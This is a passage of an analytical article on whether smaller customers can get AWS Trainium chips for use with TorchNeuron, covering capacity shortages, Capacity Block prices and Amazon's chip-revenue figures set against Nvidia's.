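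Large AI companies can still use TorchNeuron for research. Their scientists try many ideas that never reach production, and don't want to write kernels for an experiment that may last a day. Eager mode lets them test an idea on Trainium and write kernels only if it proves useful. These companies would mainly benefit from faster experiments, while a small team might not be able to use Trainium at all without TorchNeuron.

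### Whether smaller customers can rent the chips

Demand for Trainium has exceeded AWS's supply all year. In its results for the fourth quarter of 2025, Amazon said Trainium2 was fully subscribed and that it had delivered 1.4 million of the chips. After the first quarter of 2026, Converge Digest reported that Trainium2 was still largely sold out and Trainium3 was nearly fully subscribed.

The shortage extends to AWS as a whole. In October, Jassy said on a podcast that AWS had sold all its large blocks of capacity for 2026, most of those for 2027 and "a good chunk" of those for 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Large AWS Capacity Blocks Are Sold Out for 2026* (2026). He also said that month that AWS installs an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds, or more than 6,000 a day, presumably including Nvidia's. Millward quotes him as saying customers take them almost as quickly.

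AWS keeps some capacity for customers without large contracts, but InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) reports that some users have had trouble getting even ordinary machines on demand, and that other cloud companies have similar shortages. A team that can't get Trainium may therefore have trouble getting GPUs too. This gives TorchNeuron another use, since a program that runs on both kinds of chip can use whichever is available.

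Capacity Blocks are the most practical way for a small customer to get a Trn2 machine. Customers can book them up to eight weeks ahead, for periods from one day to several weeks. The August list offers these machines:

| Machine | Where AWS offers blocks | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Trn2 with 1 chip | Melbourne and São Paulo | $2.24 |
| Trn2 with 16 chips | Ohio | $35.76 |
| p5en with 8 H200 GPUs | 11 regions | $49.93 to $54.92 |

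In September, AWS's documentation still listed the full-size Trn2 machine in only one region, which was outside Europe. A European company whose data has to stay in Europe couldn't reserve one, though it could reserve a p5en in London, Stockholm or Spain.

A day on the one-chip machine costs about $54, which is cheap enough for a student or small company to test whether a model runs and how fast. A single H100 in São Paulo costs about $113 a day. Customers can't use the one-chip machine to test how well a model runs across many chips, and a block with a listed price may not be available on the day they want it.

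Trn3 is harder to get. It isn't on the August list, and Hugging Face got its test machine through a partnership with AWS. Smaller customers without such a partnership will probably have to ask AWS's sales staff and may have to wait. They can develop on Trn2 in the meantime, but they can't test MXFP8 there or measure how much faster their model would run on Trn3.

Direct sales from late 2027 may not relieve the shortage. Jassy told investors that advanced chip companies all depend on the same manufacturer, which gives each an allocation. Ehsan concludes that every Trainium chip Amazon sells is one that AWS can't rent out. Amazon hasn't named a buyer, a price or the generation of chip it will sell, so a small company can't plan around these sales yet.

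### What the sales figures can show

Amazon's chip business is growing fast, but Amazon has changed what it counts from quarter to quarter:

| Results for | What the figure includes | Sales at an annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Trainium and Graviton | Over $10 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | Trainium, Graviton and Nitro | Over $20 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | "Its chips business" | Over $25 billion |
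| Third quarter of 2026 | Trainium and Graviton | Over $25 billion |

(The annual rate is the latest pace of sales extended over a full year. Nitro is the hardware that handles networking, storage and security in AWS's machines.)

Converge Digest reports that the business grew by nearly 40% in the first quarter of 2026, so much of the rest of the apparent doubling probably came from adding Nitro. None of the figures shows Trainium's sales separately.

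On 17 November 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres, according to the news agency Xinhua. That is about 18 times Amazon's $25 billion a year when converted to a quarterly figure of a little over $6 billion.

That ratio probably exaggerates the difference in the number of chips in use. Nvidia receives the full price when it sells a chip, while Amazon rents its chips out and collects the money over five or six years. Jassy has said the chip business would have sales of $50 billion a year if it sold chips to AWS and others as an independent company would. On that measure, Nvidia is about nine times as large.

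None of these figures can show whether TorchNeuron has won any customers. Amazon's third quarter ended on 30 September, almost three weeks before the public beta. Amazon (2026) reported that AWS's sales grew 39% that quarter, to $46.0 billion, which is evidence of strong demand for cloud computing before the release. Nvidia's quarter ended in late October, only days after the beta came out. Amazon already had more than $225 billion in customer commitments for Trainium by April, months before the beta.

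Amazon's results for the last quarter of 2026 will be the first to cover a substantial period after the release, but they may not show much effect either. If AWS rents out every Trainium chip it installs, new PyTorch users can't raise its sales, because they would be renting machines that other customers would have rented. The added demand would first appear as longer waiting times or higher prices.

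Even a clear success among small customers would be hard to see in Amazon's totals. If 1,000 companies each rented a full-size Trn2 machine for a year at August's block price, together they would pay about $313 million. That is just over 1% of a business that Amazon describes only as "over $25 billion". The number of customers who rent Trainium, and how many come back after a first test, would be much better measures of TorchNeuron's success.
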